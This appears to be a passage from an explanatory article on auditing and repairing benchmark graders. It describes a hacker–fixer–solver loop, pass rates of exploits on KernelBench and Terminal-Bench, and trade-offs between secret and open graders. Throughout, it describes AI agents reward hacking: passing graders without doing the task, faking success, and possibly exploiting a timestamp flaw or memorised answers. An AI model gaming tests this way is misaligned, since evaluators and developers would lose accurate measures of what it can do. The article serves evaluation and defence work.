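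A strict enough grader would stop every exploit by rejecting everything. Zhong and colleagues' repair method guards against this with three agents:

1. A hacker tries to get full marks without doing the task.
2. A fixer changes the grader to reject the successful exploit.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the loop discards the change and gives the fixer the record of the failure.

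The cycle repeats until the hacker fails three times in a row or reaches a round limit. Unlike the models under test, the hacker can read the grader's code, which helps it find flaws that a stronger model might discover without the code. Fixers also share repairs between tasks that use the same grading software.

The hacker and fixer ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Zhong and colleagues then tested the repaired graders with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tried published exploits and attacks of its own.

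| Share of attempts that passed | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal-Bench, before | Terminal-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published exploits | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| The model's own attacks | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest solutions | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench figures come from one task, but all 100 tasks in the set have the same grader. Repairs are more difficult on Terminal-Bench because its tasks have different tests. Changing the grader can't repair some of these tasks. In one, the agent has to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

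The honest solver was essential, but the KernelBench run replaced it with a fixed reference solution to save computing time. While blocking exploits, the fixer also blocked a standard way of loading custom code, and the check missed this because the reference solution didn't use that method. The final grader stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhong and colleagues had to relax two of the defenses to get the 98% in the table.

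Terminal-Bench had a real solver, yet the share of honest attempts that passed fell by 11 percentage points. In a task on debugging a statistical model, for example, the fixer added a test that compared the agent's calculations with a reference. The test caught agents that faked success but also rejected reasonable solutions that changed the formula slightly. Other valid approaches may fail even if one solver succeeds, because its success only shows that the grader accepts some honest solution.

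### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check a grader they can't see, and graders are often wrong. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and concluded that 15.3% of these verdicts were mistaken. In 10.7% of the runs, the grader had rejected a successful result, and in 4.7% the task was broken. On WebArena, the grader had wrongly rejected 5 of 23 runs.

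Dong and colleagues relied on public records of the agents' actions and screenshots to find those errors. Secrecy didn't cause the errors, but it would have made them harder to find. After the version-history leak in SWE-bench was discovered, published transcripts also let community members work out how much it had affected the leaderboard, according to CAISI.

Hiding the tests also makes unclear instructions more harmful, because the agent can't read the tests to find out what a vague sentence means. This may be partly why hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench* lowered scores on solvable tasks. Bercovich's rule is that meeting the instructions should be enough to pass the tests. One bad test in his guide checks that the agent installed the Pandas data library, which the task never mentions.

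BlenderWorld offers a practical way to apply this rule. Fang and colleagues link each hidden criterion to the part of the task description that supports it, and at least two reviewing models check the links before the criteria become final. The agent gets the requirements behind the criteria without seeing the criteria themselves.

Finally, a sealed environment is less like real work, where programmers look up documentation, install packages and search for other people's solutions. CAISI notes that full internet access may be the most realistic way to measure the best a model can do. An offline test could underestimate a model that researches well, but internet access also lets models copy solutions, which could inflate their scores. If the difference matters, evaluators can run the tasks both ways and publish both scores.

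### Open graders and publishing after use

Besides making mistakes easier to find, an open grader lets other teams reproduce the scores and lets developers see exactly what a benchmark rewards. It also can't depend on secrecy to hide a weak check. Zhong and colleagues' experiments support this argument, because letting the hacker read the code led to stronger graders. On KernelBench, when the hacker couldn't read the code and fixes weren't shared, the repaired graders still let through 52% of the published exploits.

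But some information is less useful for testing once it is public. Even a perfectly written grader can't show whether an agent worked out twelve IDs or remembered them from a published file. Future models may also learn the grader's details in training, and blocking the agent's network access during the test doesn't prevent that.

The designer can address much of this objection by releasing the grader, transcripts, instances and answers after the round is over, as suggested earlier for seeds. This takes much more work for hand-written tasks than for generated ones, because the designer has to write replacements. Errors also stay hidden until the release, by which time people may have made decisions based on the scores.

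Designers can also publish only some of the material. CAISI suggests sharing transcripts for only a representative subset of tasks, and sharing written solutions only on request. Thaman plans to release the harness and most of the grading code but to require an access agreement for some grader components and the hidden data. For the log task, the designer could publish the generator and grader immediately and keep only the seed and answers secret. Outsiders could then test the code on their own logs, but they could also find the timestamp flaw and teach an agent to exploit it.

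### Repeating the audit

An audit can rule out only the exploits the auditing model can find. Gemini 3 Flash's repairs held up against a stronger model on KernelBench, but that model's own attacks on Terminal-Bench still passed 17% of the time. Published exploits, devised by people, worked 39% of the time. Future models may therefore be able to exploit tasks that current models cannot.

Zhong and colleagues argue that a hacker from the same generation as the models being tested tends to find the same exploits they do, because the models have similar training and abilities. If so, an audit becomes less reliable with each new generation. Thaman expects hardening to have diminishing returns unless designers keep updating it, and CVE-Bench's developers expect subtler problems as agents improve.

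A benchmark should come with the date of its last audit and the name of the model that did it. Before testing a stronger model, evaluators can have that model attack the grader and use an honest solver to check every repair. If they change the grader, they also need to rescore older models' saved submissions so that the old and new scores are comparable.
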